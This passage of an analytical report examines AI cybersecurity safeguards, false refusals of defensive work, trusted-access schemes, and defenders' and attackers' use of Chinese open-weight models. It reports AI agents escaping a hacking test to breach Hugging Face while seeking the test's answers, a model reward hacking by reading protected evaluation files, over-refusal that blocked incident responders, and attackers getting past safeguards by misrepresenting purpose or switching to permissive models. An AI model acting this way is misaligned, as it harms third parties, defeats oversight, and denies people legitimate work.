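The developers mainly address false refusals through trusted access, which bases permission on checks of the account holder rather than on claims in a prompt. OpenAI started its scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme now has two tiers and is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products.

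Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red also covers authorised penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development. Applicants describe their organisation and intended work, and OpenAI may ask for evidence of who they are. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval, and individuals can apply only for Blue.

Approval for Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval. An independent malware analyst can therefore pass OpenAI's checks for Blue and still face the standard safeguards on its latest models.

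OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the scheme by September 2026. The company also committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources, including water utilities, local governments and community banks. OpenAI does not say how many applications it rejects.

### Anthropic's scheme and the Fable–Mythos split

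Anthropic expanded its own scheme in October 2026 to three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
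| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Anthropic attributes the Red Team delays to high demand. Organisations that qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The US government helps review every applicant for the Specialized tier.

Individuals applying for the Defense tier need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also supply their registration details. For Red Team access, organisations must carry out background checks and use devices they control. A testing firm must also show a recognised accreditation, a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability, or similar evidence. A smaller firm without any of these can qualify if it is at least a year old, has two certified testers, and can provide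 a recent report or client reference.

These rules exclude some legitimate testers. A penetration tester who works alone without a registered business can get only the Defense tier, which doesn't cover penetration testing. A new firm without outside credentials has to wait until it is a year old. Even an approved firm needs a second approval before it can use the scheme for client work, which is most of what a testing firm does. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for this second approval in about a week.

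Others may be ineligible because of where they are or whom they serve. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the local legal environment, including the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI, by contrast, lists defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users.

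Approval also gives users access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while cybersecurity users need verification for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic can therefore offer the public and vetted defenders the same model under different safeguards. A developer can't keep that separation once it publishes a model's weights.

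Anthropic also offers Mythos through Claude Security, which runs the model in the background to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Customers cannot prompt the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Claude Security suits a company that wants to repair its own software, but not a tester who needs to explore a client's network.

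Access to a capable model with fewer restrictions may help defenders a lot. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that members of Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic scheme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of some of its partners, and nobody knows how many they would have found with the public models.

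### What verification leaves unsolved

A verified identity doesn't prove that a tester has permission to attack a particular system. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see from an account whether a tester has stayed within the agreed limits. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

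Both companies acknowledge that approved users can still run into refusals. Neither appears to have published a false refusal rate for these users, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem trusted access solves. Repeating CyberDualEval with approved accounts would measure this directly.

Anthropic also requires most members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Some testers can't accept that condition because of client confidentiality. Organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can avoid the condition for internal work.

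Two days is quick for a routine application, but it is a long wait for incident responders during a break-in. An organisation may not know that it needs the access until a model refuses to examine malicious code, as happened to Hugging Face. Approval helps most when a team has obtained it in advance and checked that it covers the model they plan to use.

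## Reports from defenders who used Chinese models

The best-documented defensive use of a Chinese model is Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in it suffered in July 2026. Most other accounts come from companies that sell security products or host open-weight models, and they cover the models' capabilities more than their refusals.

### The Hugging Face investigation

An AI agent got into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its models had caused the intrusion. They were taking a hacking test with reduced refusals and broke out of the test environment to look for the test's answers.

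Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the investigation. Staff had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild a timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, collect traces that could reveal the same intruder elsewhere, and separate real damage from decoy activity.

The company's staff first tried frontier models through commercial interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, with agents working through the whole log. They finished in hours what they say would usually take days.

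Some news reports gave GLM-5.2 a bigger role than Hugging Face did. Shen (2026) wrote in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that the model helped contain the attack, and Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company used it to detect the attack. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the forensic analysis. A separate monitoring system had already detected the break-in. That system uses a language model to sort security alerts, but Hugging Face doesn't identify the model.

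### Two benefits of running the model locally

Hugging Face names two benefits of using GLM-5.2: no provider could lock the investigators out, and no attacker data or logged credentials left the company's systems.

Any capable self-hosted model would have given the second benefit, whichever country it came from. That benefit also applies only to the analysis done with GLM-5.2. Some of the attack material had presumably already reached the commercial providers in the earlier requests, because the providers had to receive those requests before they could block them.

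The first benefit is only partly due to the choice of model, since any self-hosted model would have avoided the providers' blocks. GLM-5.2 could still have refused, but it evidently didn't refuse enough to stop the work. This fits CAISI's finding that it refused mainly when users stated a malicious purpose. An investigator asking what a command did would have had no such purpose to state.

The company advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives incident responders similar advice. Boudier (2026) turned the advice into a guide, *Be Ready Before the Attack*, published on Hugging Face's blog four days after the disclosure. Hugging Face has a commercial reason to promote this advice because its business depends on people using open models,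 but the advice may still be sound.

### What the case leaves open

The disclosure doesn't name the providers that blocked the work. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Antipov (2026) names the same models in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* and writes that they refused a significant part of the work, which suggests that they did some of it. Nobody has reported how many requests the staff sent or what share the safeguards blocked, so the false refusal rate in this case is unknown.

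None of these reports mentions a trusted access account at the time of the investigation, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access scheme only after the break-in. The case therefore probably shows what an incident responder with ordinary access would encounter. A team that a provider had already approved might have had a different experience.

Hugging Face also doesn't report trying a Western open-weight model, although OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron models were available in July. Those models might have refused the material or analysed it badly. Choosing GLM-5.2 still made sense, because CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released a month earlier.

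It is also hard to judge the quality of the analysis. The company's own estimate of "hours" instead of "days" compares GLM-5.2 with the usual way of doing the work, not with another model. A fast reconstruction can still contain mistakes, such as treating a decoy as a real theft. Unusually, this one could be checked against the attacker's records, because OpenAI came forward as the organisation responsible and presumably has records of what its models did. Comparing them with the GLM-5.2 timeline would show what the analysis missed.

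The timing is disputed too. *The safety penalty*, an essay from Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, argues that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. The disclosure doesn't mention a delay, and emphasises that the analysis kept up with the attacker. Both could be true, since the time lost on blocked requests could be small compared with the time the agents saved.

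### How the providers and others responded

Hugging Face wrote that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing feedback with the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini more bluntly that during an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" or flagging your account.

Reuters asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether safeguards were hindering cybersecurity work. OpenAI pointed to its blog post about adding Hugging Face to the trusted access scheme, and Anthropic did not immediately respond (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, 2026).

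However, Anthropic had explained its policy two weeks before the disclosure. In a 30 June statement quoted by The Stack, the company said it had deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. A request had to look "very clearly safe" to get through. A log full of working attack commands would be unlikely to meet that standard, so the block looks like a predictable result of the policy rather than a malfunction.

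Outside observers disagreed about what should change. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Reuters that developers should control which users get which capabilities rather than remove the safeguards. His proposal is close to what developers already attempt with trusted access.

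Sacks's argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. Blocking the analysis of an attack that has already happened hurts the victim and does little to slow an attacker who can download GLM-5.2. But applied to every task, his argument implies that American developers should match the most permissive capable model even where they still have a large lead. The capability tests suggest that in July they had a considerable lead in completing exploits.

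### Semgrep's test

Semgrep, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, tested how well several models, including GLM-5.2, did the common defensive job of finding insecure direct object references (*We have Mythos at Home*, 2026). An application with this flaw looks up a record by its number without checking that the user is allowed to see it, so someone who changes the number in a web address might see another customer's details. The flaw is hard for software to detect because the code lacks a check but contains nothing dangerous.

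Semgrep used real open-source applications and scored each model by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that the model reports):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose an application has 20 real flaws and a model reports 10, of which 6 are real. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 30% and its F1 score is 40%. A model that reports 40 flaws, of which 12 are real, has a precision of 30%, a recall of 60% and the same F1 score, even though it misses fewer flaws and gives the security team 28 false alarms to check instead of 4.

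The results also depended on the harness, the software that feeds code to a model and guides it through the task:

| Model | Harness | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep's own product | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Semgrep's own product | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | Simple | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8/4.7 | Claude Code | 28% |
| MiniMax M3 | Simple | 23% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Simple | 22% |
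| GPT-5.5 | Codex (assumed) | 20% |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | Simple | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Simple | 17% |

Semgrep reports a single score of 32% for Claude Code in its text, roughly the average of the two Claude Code rows in its table. GLM-5.2 therefore leads Claude Code by 2, 7 or 11 points, depending on which score is used. The harness had a much larger effect, raising GPT-5.5's score from 20% to 61%. Semgrep's own product lists an application's entry points and directs the model to them, whereas the simple harness gave the open-weight models only a prompt with some hints.

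The company sells the product that came first, so it benefits from the finding that harnesses matter, but it has no obvious reason to favour GLM-5.2 over Claude. It warns that this was one task, one dataset and one run, and that the comparison isn't like for like. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?*, a later audit of its benchmark, supports the warning about single runs. Some of the systems it examined found more flaws, but reported the extra ones in only one or two of five runs. The frontier models found fewer flaws but reported nearly the same ones each time.

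The test includes a Western open-weight model, which provides some of the comparison missing from the Hugging Face case. GLM-5.2 scored more than twice as high as Nvidia's Nemotron, but DeepSeek V4 scored slightly lower than Nemotron, and the other two Chinese models scored only a few points higher. The advantage therefore seems specific to GLM-5.2 rather than shared by Chinese models in general. The test also involved searching source code, which is a different skill from reconstructing an attack from logs.

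Semgrep doesn't discuss refusals, so the test provides little evidence about whether GLM-5.2's permissiveness helped. Closed models usually accept this kind of code review, and a defender might choose GLM-5.2 for it simply because it is cheap. Semgrep put the cost at about 17 cents for each real flaw found.

In August, Semgrep repeated the test with the newer GLM-5.3 and concluded in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* that the model was catching up with the frontier but hadn't reached it yet. This verdict was more modest than the one in June, when the weaker GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code.

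### Graphistry and other practitioners

Graphistry, which sells software for investigating security data, tested models on work closer to Hugging Face's task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models in these security investigation tests, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Graphistry called it the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for a "frontier-like" experience.

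That recommendation came about three weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure, so hindsight can't have influenced it. Without scores or details of the tasks, though, it is hard to know how far to trust the "on a par" claim.

In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo tested how well an earlier generation of models found bugs. Open-weight models generally trailed Claude Opus on harder targets, although a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1, however, matched Opus throughout. It uses the same base model as GLM-5, so Iozzo attributes its improvement over GLM-5 to post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model works on tasks. This result is more believable because GLM-5.1 did better than an Opus model in Lebovic's scenarios, which were based on private vulnerabilities.

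Accounts of actual use are much thinner. The opening letter in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* mentions that the writer's team recently had its "own version" of Hugging Face's experience, but gives no details there. The related letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong* accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests but objects to safeguards that also block defensive work.

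David Bianco of Cisco Talos gives the fullest argument for self-hosting by a practitioner. Bianco calls the work lost to refusals a "safety penalty" and argues that an organisation should have the final say over what its AI may do. The organisation could still use safeguards, but it would choose them itself. Bianco also recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse legitimate work. Few teams seem to have published such figures, which would be far more useful than repeating the Hugging Face story.

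The essay exaggerates when it calls GLM-5.2 "unconstrained", because the model does have trained refusals, even if they rarely interfere with security work.

The risk of losing access altogether is another reason to keep a local model. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that the suspension raised doubts about the reliability of American AI services. A security team that had built its work around Fable would have had to find a replacement, even if the model had never refused a request.

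### Hardware and staff

Hugging Face could switch to GLM-5.2 quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business. Bianco points out that most organisations lack the equipment and expertise to do the same. Buying suitable processors can take months, the initial cost is high, and few security teams employ people who know how to run large models.

GLM-5.2's size explains much of the expense. It has roughly 750 billion parameters. Only about 40 billion are active for any one token, which reduces computation, but the whole model still has to be in memory to run at a practical speed. The weights take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to about 375 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The material being analysed requires additional memory.

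Readers of Hugging Face's disclosure argued about what this means for smaller companies. One asked whether a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model would be good enough to analyse such an attack, or whether a company needed a top-end server. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough for forensic work. Neither offered test results, though how small a useful model can be matters a great deal to a local council or a small testing firm.

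A company can instead rent a cloud provider's machines and run its chosen model there, without the model developer's filters. Bianco warns that dedicated capacity is often scarce and that shared services can bring back the filters and the concerns about sharing data. A company can also keep using closed models for most work and send only refused tasks to a local model, which costs less but leaves the team with two systems to maintain. Bianco also suggests that organisations in the same industry could pay for a shared model. They would have to agree on rules for it, and they would all need it at once if the whole industry were attacked.

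### Code quality and provenance

Developers' benchmark scores may overstate how capable these models are. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. CAISI wrote its own software engineering test so that the answers couldn't have been in the training data, and GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on it. A defender who uses GLM-5.2 to patch a flaw should probably expect more mistakes than Z.ai's figures suggest.

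Z.ai also disclosed that GLM-5.2 was more prone than GLM-5.1 to reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly. During training, GLM-5.2 read protected evaluation files and fetched reference solutions, so Z.ai built a guard against this. Semgrep praised the company for its honesty. Reward hacking is particularly concerning in security work because a model might make a test pass without fixing the underlying flaw. Closed models do this too, which is a reason to check any model's work.

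Graphistry recommended GLM-5.2, although its researchers suggested that the model might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, an accusation similar to the one against Moonshot. Axios reported the suggestion without evidence for it, and Z.ai, which made the model, did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

Z.ai has published GLM-5.2's weights but not its training data or full training process. A security team can control where the model runs and what it can access, but it can't check what the model learned from.

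Employers and clients can also forbid Chinese models. No published survey appears to show how many do, or how many security teams use the models. A ban on Chinese suppliers would probably cover GLM-5.2 running on an office server in London, but a ban on sending company data to Chinese services might not. A penetration tester may have to follow both their employer's rules and each client's.

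## Reports of attacks that used Chinese models

Attackers use Chinese open-weight models, but there is little evidence that the models' weaker safeguards made any particular attack succeed. To show that they did, an investigator would have to establish that the attacker used AI, that the model was a Chinese open-weight one, that it gave help a Western service would have refused, and that this help changed the outcome. Most published reports cover only the use of AI and, sometimes, the choice of model.

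### The NCSC's statement

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Its blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents through an attack. Developers originally built them for authorised security testing. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold in a network.

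According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said that attackers' costs had fallen largely because the frameworks are widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers offer unauthorized access to hosted models, which can include closed American ones. In Martin's account, the agency names six frameworks but no model, and doesn't say which country the open models come from. Many are probably Chinese, since Chinese companies publish most of the capable open models.

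The NCSC reported that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing they couldn't already get. It says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, so attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. AI therefore seems to have increased the number of organisations attackers can reach more than the damage they can do to a well-defended one.

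Three weeks earlier, officials had warned that attacks would rise, but experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of software flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This is compatible with the later statement because the attacks the NCSC described relied on familiar weaknesses. The security company Wiz noticed a similar change. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes recent "explosive growth" in successful attacks by agents.

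### The FBI's two warnings

The best evidence on which models attackers choose comes from an FBI alert of 13 November about ARTEX, the framework that the NCSC considers predominant. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users must connect it to one, which can be Claude or GPT as well as DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that Chinese models are the most common in ARTEX installations controlled by attackers, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate. It attributes this to their capabilities, their fairly low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails" when the work is presented as penetration testing.

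The last reason is consistent with CyberDualEval, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash almost never refused. But cost alone might explain the choice, since UK AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was far cheaper to run than Claude. That difference would matter to an attacker who runs agents against hundreds of organisations, even if both models would help.

The alert doesn't say how many installations investigators examined or what share used DeepSeek. It also doesn't say whether attackers ran DeepSeek's weights themselves or paid for a hosted service. It cites two outside sources for the finding. It also cites one of them for a set of attacks in South Korea, so a few campaigns may account for much of the evidence.

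ARTEX itself appears to be Chinese. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal identified ARTEX's developer as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Headlines about a "Chinese AI tool" are therefore easy to misread, because attackers can use ARTEX with an American model. Users of a Chinese framework may also be more likely than other attackers to choose Chinese models, so the FBI's finding may not apply to attackers in general.

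In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Some intruders gained privileged access to a network in under three hours. Greig reports that Microsoft said Chinese state-backed hackers used ARTEX in an attack on ConnectWise, an American software company.

The scale of the ConnectWise attack is unclear. The original alert said that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream tenants, meaning separate customer environments. A copy of the alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins to them. Some of those attempts may have failed, so the hackers could have reached far fewer customers.

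By early November, researchers had also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers rather than attackers, and the count excludes installations on private networks or behind firewalls. The developer withdrew the original code on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remain available.

On 5 December, the FBI published a second warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in both documents. The warning describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Its technical details mention ARTEX but no AI model, and it refers readers to the November alert for more on the framework.

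The difference between the two warnings is understandable. A victim can sometimes recognise ARTEX from traces such as file names, and can suspect that an agent was involved from the speed of an attack. But the attacker's messages to the model normally don't pass through the victim's network, so investigators usually need the attacker's machine or the model host's records to identify the model.

Attackers may also be using models at other people's expense. Greig reports that Amazon found groups linked to China using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services on a large scale. The groups used the stolen access to run the AI that looked for more credentials. When attackers use a closed model this way, their activity appears under a legitimate customer's account, so banning the account punishes the victim.

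### A campaign that used DeepSeek's own service

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a case with unusually good evidence. An AI agent working for a Chinese-speaking attacker accidentally made its operator's home directory public, including logs, target lists and configuration files. The logs include the model's name and a record of what it did in a session on 7 May 2026.

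The attacker, whom Unit 42 places in Zhuhai, used DeepSeek to run the agent and had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. DeepSeek chose software to target, looked for organisations that used it, and tried to break in. In one search, it sampled about 100 systems from a list of 25,209 in China, checked roughly 40, found three running vulnerable versions and got into none of them.

The same attacker had more success with manual attacks. Unit 42 confirmed that in these campaigns the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The two kinds of attack had more than 460 targets in total.

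Unit 42 argues that the automated attacks nearly worked, since only the targets' settings stopped them. That may be true, but many attacks fail for that kind of reason. It also says the system did "hundreds of hours" of manual analysis in minutes, which seems high for a session that sampled about 100 addresses. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against AI-assisted attacks, so it benefits if customers find the threat alarming. However, the session log breaks off and the attacker had deleted one target list, so Unit 42 may have missed some successful attacks.

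OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. After further attempts, OpenAI disabled an account that it believes was linked to the campaign, before Unit 42 had shared its findings. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably led the attacker to choose DeepSeek as the more permissive model.

That explanation is plausible but not certain. The surviving Claude Code history has only ten entries, which were connection tests, model checks and one installation request, so it contains no sign that Claude refused to help with an attack. OpenAI hasn't published the requests it refused, and they may have differed from those that DeepSeek accepted. The agent's software also included a jailbreaking feature, so the case can't show how DeepSeek would have responded without it.

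An American model may have contributed to the successful attacks. The attacker had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to folders used to develop exploits. Unit 42 found a "notable" overlap between those folders and the successful campaigns, but the chat logs were missing, so it could not confirm that the attacker had used Codex in those campaigns.

The attacker used DeepSeek through the company's own API rather than by running the weights, so DeepSeek could have screened the requests or closed the account, as OpenAI did. Unit 42 doesn't report that DeepSeek took either step. The case is evidence of a difference between the two companies' services, and the release of DeepSeek's weights played no direct part in it.

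### Qwen in malware, and talk about GLM-5.2

In an earlier case, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, discovered an information-stealing program called LAMEHUG in mid-2025. While running, the program sent requests to the AI model Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face's API. The Russian state hacking group APT28 used LAMEHUG against Ukrainian government agencies, according to SnailSploit's *Weaponized AI Supply Chain*.

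Here the malware itself contacted the model, which gave investigators much better evidence of the model's identity than they usually get. APT28's reason for choosing Qwen is less clear. The group may have chosen it for convenience, since it was free to download, available from a popular host and good at writing code. SnailSploit, a much weaker source than CERT-UA, doesn't establish that a Western model would have refused or that Qwen made the theft more successful.

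There is less evidence about GLM-5.2. In June 2026, Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak the model for hacking tasks. The discussions show interest in the model, but not that anyone used it in an attack.

The reports differ most in what they establish about refusals and outcomes:

| Report | Chinese open-weight model | Help that a Western service would have refused | Effect on the outcome |
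| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCSC, November 2026 | "Open models", none named | No evidence | More speed and scale, no new weaknesses |
| FBI, November 2026 | Mostly DeepSeek Flash | Plausible, but no direct comparison | Faster and larger campaigns, but no comparison between models |
| FBI, December 2026 | None named in the technical details | No evidence | Faster attacks, but no comparison between models |
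| Unit 42 | DeepSeek | Some evidence, from OpenAI's refusals | No confirmed break-in by the automated attacks |
| SnailSploit on LAMEHUG | Qwen2.5-Coder | No evidence | Unknown |

All five reports describe attackers using AI, but none shows that an attack succeeded because a Chinese model complied with a request that an American service had refused.

### Misuse of closed American models

Attackers have also had substantial help from closed American models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed "with high confidence" was sponsored by China had used Claude Code to carry out a hacking campaign. The company called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", according to The Blaze's *Unprecedented*. Axios adds that the hackers first had to misrepresent the purpose of the work to Claude.

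In that case, Claude's trained refusals didn't prevent the attack, but because Claude is a closed service, Anthropic was able to detect the activity and publish an account of it. Monitoring may still protect others even if it comes too late to help the first victims.

Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* provides broader evidence from logs that AI applications had left on attackers' machines. None of the models' safeguards gave much protection, and most attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques.

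One attacker, who appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object as the tool's purpose became clearer, but it had already supplied a basic version. Closed models showed the same problem in CyberDualEval, where they sometimes finished the work before refusing.

Talos describes another attacker who switched from a model that refused a task to an "uncensored" one that completed it. This is the clearest example of someone getting around a refusal by changing models. Talos doesn't name either model in its summary, so the case can't be counted as an example of a Chinese model helping an attacker.

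Talos found that attackers' skill also made a large difference. Novices could produce working malware but struggled to improve it, while experts built far more powerful tools. The FBI, however, says that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex operations. Both could be right, because ARTEX comes with much of the workflow already built, whereas many of the people Talos studied were building their own tools.

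Lawfare describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and met very little resistance. The models supplied much of the technical ability the hacker seemed to lack. Lawfare argues that the same person could now get similar results with Qwen 3.6, which can run locally, and that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model.

The general argument is sound. UK AISI found that the best open-weight models lag closed models by months, so they soon reach the level of any particular closed model. The claim about Qwen 3.6 is less certain, because Lawfare cites the model as an example and doesn't report a test. Lebovic's results for a small Qwen model give the claim some support.

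These cases mostly involve older services. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came before the stricter filters that closed providers introduced in 2026. Judging by CyberDualEval, someone repeating the 2025 attacks with a current service would probably be refused more often. But attackers can still use closed models through stolen accounts and resellers, and some requests still get past the filters.

### Why self-hosted models leave fewer traces

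Public reports are a biased sample of attacks, because some kinds of AI use are much easier to detect than others. The provider of a closed model can find misuse in its own records. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, draws on Gemini, investigations of break-ins and Google's own research. Three months earlier, the group had reported that attackers were using AI to do reconnaissance, write deceptive messages and develop malware faster.

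If an attacker runs DeepSeek or GLM on their own hardware, the developer has no record of the requests. Investigators then have to rely on a mistake by the attacker, an informant, a seized computer or traces in the victim's network, and those traces rarely identify the model. If an open-weight model runs on a hosted service, the host can see the requests, but it may not check them for hacking or publish what it finds.

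The number of reported cases depends on both how common each kind of attack is and how often it comes to light:

$$\frac{R_s}{R_c}=\frac{N_s}{N_c}\times\frac{d_s}{d_c}$$

Here $N_s$ and $N_c$ are the numbers of attacks using self-hosted and closed models, $d_s$ and $d_c$ are the shares of those attacks that become public with the model identified, and $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the resulting numbers of reported cases.

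As an invented example, suppose attackers carry out 300 attacks with self-hosted models and 100 with closed ones. If 2% of the self-hosted attacks and 20% of the closed-model attacks become public, there will be 6 reports of the first kind and 20 of the second. Someone counting reports would conclude that attackers used closed models more than three times as often as self-hosted ones, when they actually used self-hosted models three times as often. Nobody knows the real detection rates.

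The small number of named cases doesn't show how often attackers use Chinese models. Six reported cases could come from 300 attacks if 2% were detected, or from 12 attacks if 50% were detected.

In the best-documented cases, attackers reached Chinese models through hosted services. Unit 42's attacker used DeepSeek's interface, and LAMEHUG used Hugging Face's. Most attackers may do this because a hosted model is cheap and needs no special hardware. But self-hosted attacks would be harder to find, so hosted ones could dominate the documented cases even if self-hosting were more common.

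The sources have other biases. Talos's sample probably overrepresents closed models because it collected logs from machines running applications such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Unit 42 learned about its case only because the attacker's agent exposed the files. Both sources are likely to miss careful attackers.

The FBI's finding about ARTEX is less vulnerable to this problem because it is based on attackers' installations, not a model provider's logs. If investigators published how many installations they examined, which models were connected to each, and how attackers reached those models, researchers could estimate how much of this activity involves Chinese weights running outside any developer's control. Those details still would not show whether the attackers would have failed with another model. To determine that, researchers would need to find cases in which an attacker tried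 the same task with both models and kept the logs.

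## What governments require and what developers do before release

Chinese regulators require AI services to refuse many kinds of request, but the rules mostly concern political and social content, with little on hacking. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to train models to refuse requests for prohibited political and social content than requests for help with hacking. This is a plausible explanation for the test results, but not the only one.

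### China's content rules

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. Providers must restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, according to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. The restrictions also cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and false information. They don't name cyberattacks, but they include a general ban on content that other laws prohibit.

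A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and tell the authorities. This could apply to a hacker using a company's chatbot, but it requires only a system-level safeguard, which does not affect a copy of the model on the hacker's own machine.

The measures apply to services offered to the public in China. They do not cover a tester in Britain who runs Qwen on an office computer, but the tester may still encounter political refusals that Alibaba trained into the weights.

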